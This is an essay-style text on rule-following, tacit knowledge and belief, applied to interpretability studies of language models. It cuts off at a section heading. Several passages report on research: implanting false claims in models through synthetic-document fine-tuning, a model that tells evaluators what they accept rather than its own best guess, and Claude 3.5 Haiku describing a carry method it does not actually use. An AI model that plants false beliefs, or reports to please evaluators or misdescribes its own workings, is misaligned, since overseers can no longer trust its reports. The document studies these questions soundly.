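Quine counted behaviour as guided by a rule only if the person knows the rule and can state it. That is too strict for machines, since it would mean that a pocket calculator is not guided by its own program. His point that guiding is a matter of cause and effect is useful without this requirement. For example, the output of the mislabelled sorting program fits both merge sort and bubble sort, but only the bubble-sort instructions guide it, because they produce it.

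### The chess program and its queen

A description can be useful even when nothing inside the system corresponds to it. In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett recalls hearing the designer of one chess program criticise a rival program for thinking that it should get its queen out early. Dennett thought this was a good thing to say. It was true of how the program played, and an opponent who believed it could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

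The habit came from other parts of the program working together. For example, a program that scores positions partly by how many squares its pieces attack will tend to favour an active queen. No sentence in the program states this habit, so a programmer who wanted to remove it would have to adjust the scoring, which would change other moves as well.

Dennett told the story in a review of Jerry Fodor's theory that people think in an inner language. Fodor had written that organisms differ from other systems because their behaviour is caused partly by a representation of the rules they follow. Dennett questioned whether this was true of simple creatures. A diving bell settles at a certain depth through shrinking corrections, presumably without computing anything, and he wondered whether a fish that keeps to its proper depth is doing anything importantly different. He suggested that a system's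 organisation can embody a rule without the system representing it explicitly.

Dennett also described a regress about readers. A representation needs a user, someone or something it is a representation for. If the user has to understand it as a person understands a sentence, the user is a little person inside the head, who needs representations and a user too. Dennett thought that computers showed a way out. In a computer, switching machinery carries a command to the part that executes it, and nobody in between has to understand the command. He therefore described data structures as representations that, in effect, "understand themselves". The switching machinery stops this regress, as the loop stops Carroll's.

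### Information that is not quite belief

Some information in a mind guides behaviour without being a belief. Most English speakers will shorten "Who do you want to beat?" to "Who do you wanna beat?", but they won't shorten "Who do you want to win?" to "Who do you wanna win?". Their language processing is evidently sensitive to some difference between the two questions, though few of them could say what it is.

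*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich, 1978) gave the name "subdoxastic", meaning "below belief", to states that help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. Stich proposed two features that beliefs have and subdoxastic states lack. People have conscious access to their beliefs, and so can normally report them. Beliefs are also inferentially integrated, which means that nearly any belief can combine with nearly any other to yield a conclusion.

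Suppose that a linguist's language system uses a grammatical rule, and that the linguist believes that if the rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken. The linguist may still agree with Chomsky for years, because the rule is available for processing sentences and for almost nothing else. If the linguist also believed that the rule holds, they would easily conclude that Chomsky is mistaken.

The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans used poison to illustrate the same contrast. A rat that has been ill after eating something may avoid it from then on. A person who believes the substance is poisonous may also avoid it, lock it away from children, or serve it to an enemy. The person's belief can contribute to many different plans, while the rat's state only leads it to avoid the food.

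Access and integration usually occur together, but one could occur without the other. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a post on the Brains blog with the same title as Stich's paper, describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge that a grammatical principle is true and believes that if it is true, Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. This person is in much the same position as Carroll's Tortoise. We would probably say that they believe the principle and are reasoning badly, which suggests that integration is not strictly necessary for belief. For an AI system, access and integration need separate tests, one of whether the system can report a piece of information and one of whether it can use the information for tasks unlike the one in which it was learned.

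### A test for tacit knowledge

In 1981, Evans also proposed a way to answer the kind of question Quine had raised, and Martin Davies developed it during the 1980s. Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which makes a hundred sentences such as "Ann runs". One theory of the language has a hundred entries, one for the meaning of each sentence. Another has 21 entries, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for how a name and a predicate combine. Both theories give the same meanings for all hundred sentences, so a speaker who understands the whole language fits both.

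The theories differ in what they imply about causes. By Evans's test, a speaker tacitly knows the 21-part theory if they have a single inner state for "Ann" that helps explain why they understand all ten sentences containing "Ann", and likewise for the other words. A speaker with a hundred unconnected states, one per sentence, tacitly knows only the list.

If an injury destroys the first speaker's state for "Ann", that speaker should lose all ten sentences together, while an injury to the second speaker could remove "Ann runs" and leave "Ann sings". The first speaker could hear a new name in one or two sentences and then understand it with every other predicate, whereas the second would have to learn each new sentence separately. Davies added revision as another source of evidence. If the first speaker comes to think that "Ann" names someone else, their understanding of all ten sentences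 should change together.

The test doesn't require asking the speaker anything, so researchers can also run it on a language model by intervening on its activations. Lindsey and colleagues did something like this when they replaced Texas with California in a model's activations. To meet Evans's standard, the same replacement would have to change the answers to many different questions about Texas in the appropriate ways.

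A system that passes the test has machinery whose parts correspond to the parts of the rule, but it need not contain a statement of the rule. It can therefore have tacit knowledge of the rule, in this sense, without any declarative belief about it.

### When a description runs

In the cases so far, the rule was either a sentence that needed something to apply it or a pattern in how a mechanism worked. In an ordinary computer, a rule can be a written sentence that also causes what the machine does. An interpreter is a program that reads another program, or a set of rules, as data and carries it out one step at a time. Suppose an online shop keeps its delivery policy in a text file, with the line "free delivery if the order is over 50 pounds". Its software reads the file and applies the rule each time a customer pays. If someone changes 50 to 30, the next order for 40 pounds is delivered free.

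The file affects the shop's behaviour only because the interpreter reads it. The interpreter's own procedure is not in the file, so changing that procedure does not change the file. If a programmer alters the interpreter so that "over" means "at least", an order for exactly 50 pounds now qualifies under the original line.

No amount of text can give an interpreter to a machine that lacks one. Ari, who commented on Yudkowsky's post, observed that some computers can reprogram themselves and others can't, and that no programming will turn the second kind into the first.

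Some theories of the human mind have a similar division. *Understanding ACT-R* (Whitehill, 2013) explains John Anderson's model of memory and problem solving. ACT-R has declarative knowledge (facts and current goals) and procedural knowledge (if-then "production rules"). A production rule can fire when the facts and goals in memory match its "if" part.

Whitehill works through the sum 36 + 23 with six production rules. When the goal is to add two numbers, one rule sets a subgoal to go through the columns. Another selects the rightmost column. A third applies because 6 + 3 is less than 10, and it writes 9. The rule for selecting a column then fires again, and the model writes 5 for 3 + 2. There is no third column, so the remaining rules close the subgoal and then the goal, and the answer is 59.

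Changing the student's declarative knowledge affects the answer only if the machinery uses the fact that was changed or added. If the student has memorised single-digit sums, changing the stored fact "6 + 3 = 9" to "6 + 3 = 8" makes the answer 58. But adding the fact "I always start with the leftmost column" changes neither the answer nor the order of the steps, because none of the six rules has a condition that mentions it.

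Practice can stop a stored fact from affecting behavior. In ACT-R, a student who has done the same sum many times may form a new production rule, "if the goal is to add 36 and 23, then write 59". Anderson called this proceduralization. When the new rule fires in place of the six old rules, the student no longer looks up 6 + 3, so changing that fact will not affect the answer. Whitehill notes that the theory does not specify when this happens. In *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, Conway-Smith (2026) extends the idea to people's control of their own minds and proposes that explicit strategies for directing attention or managing emotion become automatic routines with practice.

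Similarly, programmers compile a program by translating it once into instructions that the processor can run directly. If they edit the original text afterwards, the compiled version runs as before until they compile it again. A description may therefore have shaped a process but no longer be connected to it.

### 3-Lisp: a program that can edit its own interpreter

In his 1982 MIT doctoral thesis, Brian Cantwell Smith extended the connection to the interpreter. He began from the assumption, common in AI, that an intelligent machine will contain parts that outside observers can read as statements of what it knows, and that these parts help cause the behaviour that shows this knowledge. He called this the knowledge representation hypothesis. The chess program's preference for bringing its queen out early is not represented in this way, because no part of the program can be read as stating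 that preference. Smith wanted to build a system that represented knowledge of its own operation in this way.

He designed 3-Lisp, a variant of the programming language Lisp. Programs in 3-Lisp have the same form as the data they work on. While an interpreter runs a program, it keeps track of two things that the program can't normally access: the value of each variable, and what remains to be done with the result of the current step. In 3-Lisp, a program can call a reflective procedure, which receives both as ordinary data, along with the expression that the interpreter is processing. The procedure can inspect and change them, then let the computation continue.

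For example, suppose x is 5 and the program is about to compute x + 2. If it first calls a reflective procedure that changes the recorded value of x to 10, the result is 12 instead of 7. Another reflective procedure could replace the record of what remains to be done, so the program never reaches the addition. These records describe the state of the computation accurately because the interpreter works from them.

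A reflective procedure runs as though it were part of the interpreter, so it needs its own interpreter one level up. That interpreter may need another, since a procedure at any level can reflect again. In principle, 3-Lisp has an infinite tower of interpreters, which closely resembles the Tortoise's notebook. It can still run on a finite machine because all the interpreters above a certain level behave in the standard way, and the underlying implementation can produce the same effect without running them. It constructs another level only when a program reflects that far. The implementation is ordinary machinery that a 3-Lisp program cannot edit, so here too the regress ends in something that runs without a further description.

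### Causal connection

In a 1987 paper on computational reflection, Pattie Maes defined this kind of link in general terms. A system is causally connected to the thing it represents if a change in either one leads to a corresponding change in the other. Her example was a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes to match, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves there. She called a system reflective if it has this two-way connection with a representation of itself.

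Maes described two ways to make a system and its self-representation agree. In languages like 3-Lisp, the system runs by using its self-representation, so the two automatically agree. Alternatively, a system can contain statements about itself, such as that it must finish a task within a certain time. These are easier to write and need not cover everything the system does. But they can easily be false, because the system needs additional machinery to work out how to make them true.

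An AI system's description of itself in ordinary language is much more like a statement about a time limit than like a 3-Lisp interpreter's records. The description may be accurate, but the form of the sentence doesn't guarantee that the description controls the system's behavior.

### Testing for a connection

Maes's definition suggests a practical test, which is to edit only the description and see whether the process changes, then edit only the process and see whether the description changes.

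| | Editing the process changes the description | Editing the process leaves the description as it was |
|---|---|---|
| **Editing the description changes the process** | Maes's robot arm; the records in 3-Lisp | the shop's delivery file |
| **Editing the description leaves the process as it was** | a log that a program writes as it runs | the washing machine's manual |

Unlike the delivery file, the log is evidence of what the program did, although deleting a line from it will not undo anything. Controlling a system requires that its descriptions affect its processes, while trusting its reports requires that its processes affect its descriptions. A system may have either connection without the other.

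A change in the software's behavior is evidence that it follows a stated rule only if the change matches the edit to that rule. Suppose someone lowers the shop's threshold for free delivery from 50 pounds to 30. If orders between 30 and 50 pounds now ship free and all others are handled as before, that is evidence that the software follows the rule. If the software crashes, the file has affected the process, but the crash doesn't show that the software follows the rule. If nothing changes, the software may be reading a second copy of the file or a compiled version.

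In a language model, it is harder to change the description of a skill without changing the skill itself, or the reverse. The description might be in the prompt, in the model's written reasoning or in the weights. A researcher can edit the first two directly, but the weights hold both the description and the skill, and a round of training may alter both. Suppose a developer trains a model to add by a new method, and the model then describes that method correctly. If the training examples included explanations, the model may have learned the method from the worked sums and the description from the explanations, with no connection between them. To rule this out, the developer would have to train the model on sums alone and then ask it how it adds.

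## How a language model holds a fact, and what counts as believing it

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model can combine the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. It has to compute the answer with its weights, because no file inside the model lists either fact.

### From "Dallas" to "Austin"

Lindsey and colleagues traced this computation in a substitute network, where features take the place of Claude 3.5 Haiku's neurons, and then tested the main links by intervening on the model itself. In simplified form, the route has four steps:

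1. Features for Dallas become active and activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate a second group, which pushes the output towards the name of some capital.
3. The Texas features and this second group together activate features that push the output towards "Austin".
4. "Austin" gets the highest score of any token.

Disrupting a step produced the expected kind of mistake. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the group of features that pushes towards capitals, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. But the step from a place to its capital may not work equally well for every place. Replacing Texas with somewhere other than a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention.

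People believe that Paris is the capital of France even when they are asleep, and philosophers call such a belief dispositional. They call a judgement that someone is actively making occurrent. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) suggests that a neural network would encode dispositional beliefs in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations. Before anyone enters the prompt, the model holds the fact that Dallas is in Texas only in the sense that its weights would turn activity representing Dallas into activity representing Texas.

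Recalling a fact therefore requires cognitive machinery. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a belief stays in storage until a sequitur retrieves it. In the language model, the same weights apparently both store the fact and retrieve it.

### One set of weights for facts and skills

Yudkowsky's scheme and ACT-R both separate beliefs from the processes that use them. A transformer has no such division, because one training process adjusts a single set of weights that encodes both its knowledge and its behavior.

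Some systems bring the division back by adding a second store. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses language agents, programs built around a language model that record observations, plans and goals as English sentences in a file. In 2023, Park and colleagues put such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and the agent invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Editing the sentence about the party would presumably change what the agent did. But the language model still has to interpret that sentence using information about parties stored in its weights.

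An experiment by Meng and colleagues in 2022, which Chalmers describes, gives some reason to think that the distinction between beliefs and machinery fails inside the model itself. They gave the open model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that it no longer answered "Paris". Then they restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. Apart from the end of the network, a middle layer had the most effect. Researchers can change the weights there to make the model place the tower in Rome, and even advise people to fly to Rome to see it.

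But the edit worked in only one direction. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". A system that had stored the sentence "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and could reason with it, could answer in either direction. The researchers seem to have changed something more like an if-then rule, which makes the model more likely to output "Rome" when the prompt is about where the Eiffel Tower is. On this view, a model has many small procedures and no separate facts. Its "beliefs" would be an observer's summary of how those procedures behave, just as "it wants to get its queen out early" is an observer's summary of how the chess program plays.

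Content and procedure can share a location and still differ in function. An ordinary computer keeps programs and data in the same memory, and whether a string of bits is one or the other depends on how the processor uses it. In the Dallas experiment, when the content changed from Texas to California, the same procedure produced California's capital. The edited GPT-J also gave travel advice in its usual way, but with a new destination.

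A transformer has no separate memory store like a conventional computer's, but the facts it holds can still differ in how they function. A fact that the model can produce only in response to one phrase is close to a habit, while a fact that it can use in either direction, in several languages and in unfamiliar calculations behaves much more like a belief, and the methods that use it behave like machinery. The comparison with a computer is limited, because nobody can point to weights that hold one fact and do nothing else.

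The same reasoning applies to a model's beliefs about itself. A model that can state how it adds has to recall that statement, and the weights it uses to recall it may differ from the weights it uses to add.

### Three theories of belief

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief. Dispositional theories define belief by what a system would do in various circumstances. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe that it is raining is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were raining. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that even a simple program trained by reward could have beliefs in this sense. Eric Schwitzgebel's version also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system without consciousness could be a borderline believer at best.

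According to interpretive theories, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, a system has beliefs if an observer can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett also requires that this explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would, which excludes thermometers. The agent in Smallville meets this requirement easily, because little besides the goal of a party connects its conversations that day.

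Representational theories require an internal state that carries the content of the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a sentence in an internal language of thought. Chalmers does not think talk of beliefs requires such a language. He also proposes a broader category, generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70, whether or not we call these states a belief and a desire.

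Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they consider allow language agents to have beliefs. One objection is that models are too inconsistent to have beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that their beliefs are less stable than those of people or animals and depend far more on context, partly because models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) answers that training a system to predict text could still produce, as a by-product, internal states that work as beliefs, because such states would help it predict.

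Researchers can measure how consistent models are. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examines problems in which a model has to act without knowing which of two states the world is in. For each case, the researchers inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and tested how well it accounted for the model's responses to 16 prompts that asked for different outputs or decisions. They scored the fit by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The most capable models had AUCs above 0.90, and the probabilities they stated were also fairly good measures of the inferred belief. Dispositional and interpretive theorists should find this persuasive, although a number that summarises behaviour need not exist anywhere inside the model.

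In smaller models, the stated estimate and the behaviour can respond to different evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares the estimate a model states with how it continues and revises. In smaller models, telling the model a rate affected only the stated estimate, and showing it a record affected only the continuation. In two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, the stated estimate followed the record too, and Qwen3.8-27B's continuation also followed the rate it was told.

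A model might not be reporting its beliefs even if its statements match its behaviour in every test. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. Its developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they cannot check the answer directly. One system might learn to give its own best guess, and another to give whatever answer its evaluators would accept. Both could score perfectly in training. The researchers proved that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the first system, even if the feedback is always correct, though the proof does not establish how often training goes wrong.

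### Looking for beliefs inside a model

If behaviour cannot settle the matter, researchers can look for the belief itself. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four criteria for deciding whether an internal representation is a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it marks true sentences as true in areas where the model ought to know the answers.
- **Coherence:** if it marks "Austin is in Texas" as true, it marks "Austin is not in Texas" as false.
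- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, so a pattern found in geography also marks truth in medicine.
- **Use:** the model's behaviour depends on it.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. A pattern that tracked whether a sentence sounds like an encyclopaedia might score well on an accuracy test without representing truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a network to be approximately coherent. Uniformity is useful because researchers can check a representation only where they know the truth themselves, and a uniform one would let them read the model's beliefs in other areas. A model may meet any of the criteria only partly.

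The Texas features clearly meet the criterion of use, since replacing them changed the answer. But they stand for a concept, and a concept is neither true nor false. Chalmers argues that interpretability research has to move from concepts to propositions, and then to attitudes. Features for "Dallas" and "Texas" could both be active whether the thought is that Dallas is in Texas or that it is not. Even a whole proposition, such as "I win this game", could be represented as a belief, a goal or a supposition. His long-term challenge is "thought logging", a running record of a system's important attitudes. For a chess program, the record might include the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

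Current methods supply only parts of such a log, and probes come closest for beliefs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activations so that a black piece read as white, the network chose moves consistent with a white piece there. The activations therefore pass two common tests of what a state represents, since they carry information about the board and the network uses it. But such a probe needs examples whose truth is already known, and it covers only propositions that someone thought to look for.

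Methods that extract features can find content nobody anticipated, but they mostly find concepts, and some features are not even concepts. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters people, but Chalmers notes that a system can flatter without having the concept of flattery. Written reasoning comes in complete sentences, which would suit a log, but it is often an inaccurate or incomplete account of what the model computed.

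On many philosophical theories, what a state represents depends partly on its causes in the outside world, so a complete record of a model's weights and activations might not be enough to determine what it believes. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the environment, or settling for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

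Another approach is to give a model a false belief and see how far it spreads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims in *Believe It or Not*. Some claims contradicted basic knowledge, like "gravity follows an inverse cube law". Some were subtler, like "children dream in black and white". Others described invented events from just before or after the model's training data ended.

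Researchers compared three ways of implanting a claim in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Prompting put the claim in the instructions the model reads before a conversation. Direct editing made small, targeted changes to the weights. Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model further on generated documents that all treated the claim as true. The researchers typically used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim, although the effect usually appeared with 2,000 to 10,000.

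The first test was whether the model used the claim in other tasks. One false claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the normal temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked for an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on oven temperature because heat affects how long ovens last. Models that had acquired the claim through prompting or documents used it in such estimates, while directly edited models mostly did not.

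When the researchers trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of one text instead of 40,000 varied documents, it answered direct questions about as well but was much less likely to apply the claim elsewhere. Ryle would have called the information a museum-possession. Training on English documents also changed the model's answers to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so it had learned more than a response to particular words.

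The second test was whether models kept the claim when challenged. The researchers asked the model to criticise text containing the claim, and had another model argue against it. Prompted models often gave the claim up, but models trained on documents largely kept it. Longer reasoning made little difference. A Qwen model still answered 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Across the claims tested, models changed position partway through their reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

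For the third test, the researchers used probes trained to separate true statements from false ones. After either prompting or document training, these probes usually classified the false claim as true and the correct fact as false. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompted models failed the second test. A probe can apparently detect that a model is currently treating a claim as true, but that doesn't show the model would continue to do so when challenged.

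A stricter version of the test was harder to pass. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to tell true from false even among implanted claims. The probes identified most of the false ones, but missed all the invented events from after the training data ended and three of the five from before it. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were easier for the probes to detect and more fragile in behaviour. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have picked up on traces of that.

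*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief, and that models have "belief-like behavioral tendencies" rather than crisp beliefs. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-playing. Models they told to pretend did well on direct questions but poorly when asked to scrutinise their reasoning, unlike the models trained on documents. This result rules out the kind of pretence that an instruction produces, but a model could in principle keep up a role more thoroughly.

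Other results suggest that implanted beliefs do not always affect behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training shifted the sentiment of answers to directly related questions, but not behaviour on later tasks or answers to loosely related questions. These topics invite opinions as well as factual claims, which may explain part of the difference from the cake experiment. Still, success on direct questions is poor evidence that a model will act on what it has learned.

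### Information that a model does not seem to use

A medical experiment found the reverse: information was present inside a model but often missing from its answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to identify clinical hazards in 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians had judged 144 of these cases hazardous and 256 benign. In its answers, the model flagged 65 of the hazardous cases (45.1% sensitivity). A probe trained on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

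The researchers subtracted a sensitivity from an AUROC, which measure different things, and reported the result as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. Suppose a nurse gives three dangerous messages urgency scores of 9, 6 and 5, and three harmless ones scores of 3, 2 and 1. The AUROC is 100% because every dangerous message ranks above every harmless one. If the clinic responds only to scores above 7, it catches one of the three dangerous messages, so the sensitivity is 33%. Both figures describe the same scores, but the difference of 67 is not a percentage of the messages or of anything else.

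Comparing accuracy is fairer. The model's answers were right in 281 of the 400 cases, or about 70%, and the best probe was right in about 96%. Part of that difference arose because the researchers scored the answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better search, sensitivity rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

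The probe's task was also easier because who wrote a case was a strong clue to whether it was hazardous. One physician wrote half the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real patient messages, including 188 of the 256 benign cases. A classifier with no medical knowledge could be right 80% of the time by calling every physician-written case hazardous and every real message benign. This shortcut can't explain the whole result, because it would get only 132 of the 200 physician-written cases right. The best probe made only 15 errors overall, so it must have got at least 185 of them right. But a probe on the earliest layer was already 95.5% accurate, which suggests that much of the information was available from the wording before the model had done much processing.

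The probe also had the advantage of being trained on the physicians' labels, from which it learned how they distinguished hazardous from benign. The model had only a general instruction to look for hazards.

Interventions gave mixed evidence about whether the model used the information. The researchers found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but setting the 20 strongest to the levels typical of detected hazards changed none of the results. A direction calculated from the difference between the hazards the model caught and those it missed worked better. Adding it at high strength corrected 19 of the 79 misses and lost 4 of the 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and lost 5, no better than a random direction. The comparison didn't count new false alarms, so some of the corrections might reflect a general tendency to report hazards.

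Basu and colleagues write that the model "knows that it knows". Under Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion, information that doesn't affect what the model does is not a belief, even if a probe can easily read it. It is not a belief under dispositional or interpretive theories either, because it makes no difference to behaviour.

But information that goes unused in one task may be used in others. A nurse who believes that two drugs are dangerous together might overlook the combination in a long message. We would still say the nurse held the belief if they answered correctly when asked about the two drugs directly. Researchers could test Qwen similarly, by asking which of two patients to call first or how long a patient could safely wait, and then altering the hazard information in its activations. If the answers to several such questions changed appropriately, the model would have a belief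 that it often fails to apply. If only one kind of answer changed, the information would be closer to one of Stich's subdoxastic states. If none did, the probe might have found a difference in wording that the model never uses to judge danger.

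## Skills a model misdescribes and rules it states but does not follow

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers and explain how it adds them, but researchers found that its explanation did not match its computation.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Given "36+59=", the model answers in a single run, without writing any steps. Lindsey and colleagues traced this run and found two paths working in parallel. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate features for a sum of about 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature that works like one entry in an addition table, which then activates features for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

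The researchers asked the model what 36 + 59 is and then how it got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When they traced how the model produced "95" in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The reply is partly right, since the model does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9. But the researchers found no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens digits, and the rough estimate takes the place of the carry.

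Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned each ability. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations in its training text, many of which presumably describe the column method taught in schools. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights towards whatever gave the right digits, and nobody had written down the method it ended up using. Neither kind of learning required the explanation to match the method.

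This history is plausible but is not an experimental result. To test it, researchers could alter the features for the rough estimate so that the model makes different mistakes, then ask it again how it added. If adding and explaining how it adds are separate abilities, the model should still describe carrying the 1.

The reply can also be read more charitably, because "How did you get that?" can be a request for a reason to believe the answer. The column method gives a good reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95. The reply is false only as a report of what happened inside the model. Researchers use tests of introspection to find out whether models can ever give accurate reports of that kind.

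### The same machinery in other tasks

The addition-table feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that isn't about arithmetic. For example, it is active where the model has to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. The feature is also active in a table of astronomical measurements that each lasted 38 or 39 minutes, where the model predicts that a measurement starting at minute 6 will end at minute 45.

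One inner state therefore contributes to many different answers, and changing it in the *Polymer* example changed the answer in the appropriate way. This comes close to meeting Evans's test for tacit knowledge. The model can tacitly know that 6 + 9 ends in 5 and still have a false belief about how it uses this fact.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, adds in a related way. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition mechanism in the model's layer 18. Llama represents a number by its position on several circles, each of which records the remainder after division by a different number. For 17, the remainder is 1 on the circle for 2, 2 on the circle for 5, 7 on the circle for 10, and 17 on the circle for 100. To add 6 and 8, Llama adds the remainders on each circle separately. On the circle for 10, the result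 is 4, the last digit of 14. The circle for 100 could give the whole answer, but large circles are imprecise, and Goodfire's researchers think the small ones help to distinguish neighbouring numbers such as 16 and 17.

Llama uses the same mechanism for the calendar. To find the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. A person might explain that they counted through the months instead, and a model that had learned from people's explanations might well produce the same explanation. When the researchers moved the sum to other positions on the circles, Llama's answer changed to other months, which is evidence that it uses the mechanism. But they increased the activations to many times their natural size, and they describe their account as incomplete.

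### Mistakes as evidence of the method

A model's mistakes can show how it adds, even to someone who can't see its activations. The column method starts with the right-hand digits because a carry there can change every digit to the left, but a language model writes the left-hand digit first. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann studied how several small models, including Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models that write one digit at a time, deal with this. They concluded that the models look only one digit ahead.

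- **147 + 293:** The hundreds digits add up to 3. The tens digits add up to 13, so they produce a carry whatever the units are, and the first digit of the answer has to be 4.
- **147 + 255:** The hundreds digits again add up to 3, but the tens digits add up to 9. They produce a carry only if the units do. The units add up to 12, so the correct first digit is 4, but a model that looks no further than the tens has to guess between 3 and 4.

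The models rarely got the first digit wrong in sums of the first kind, but had trouble when the tens digits added up to 9. Similarly, probes could read the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time while the Mistral and Gemma models were producing the first digit. Guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a model using this shortcut would get the first digit right in 97.4% of sums of two numbers. They treated all 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally common. But 9 is the most common, because 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to it, so a better estimate is about 95%. Mistral-7B scored 94.0% and the smaller Gemma model 92.2%, which is consistent with using the shortcut. The larger Gemma model scored 98.8%, so it probably has some information about the units. When the researchers added more numbers to each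 sum, more totals became ambiguous and accuracy fell, as expected if the models use the shortcut.

A system that added the columns from right to left before writing anything would be no more likely to get 147 + 255 wrong than 147 + 293. If one of these models said it had used the column method, its pattern of mistakes would be evidence against that claim.

### Grammar that a model uses but cannot state

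English speakers follow a rule about "wanna" that few of them can state. Researchers can look for a similar gap in language models by testing grammar in two ways. They can compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and the model passes if the grammatical one is more probable. They can also show the model both sentences and ask which is correct.

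*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) used both tests on more than 121,000 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model tested in each of six families, after fine-tuning to follow instructions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Grammatical sentence is more probable | Model picks it when asked |
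|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2% | 57.3% |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1% | 82.3% |

The Llama model has information about grammar that affects what it writes but often doesn't affect its answers to questions about grammar. The information behaves like one of Stich's subdoxastic states. But Hu and Levy proposed a simpler explanation in 2023. Answering a question about two sentences takes skills besides grammar, such as following the instruction and keeping track of which sentence is number 2, and a small model may lack them.

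The gap varies between language models. It almost disappears in Qwen 3.5 and reverses in Gemma 4, partly because Gemma 4's score on the probability test, which was 85.6% before fine-tuning, fell afterwards. The gap is hard to measure in languages with little text online. In those languages, the models do only moderately better than chance on the probability test, so they have little knowledge they could fail to express.

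Both tests cover only judgments about particular sentences. A model could choose the right sentence every time and still describe the rule incorrectly, as people often do with the rules of their own language.

### When the written steps do the work

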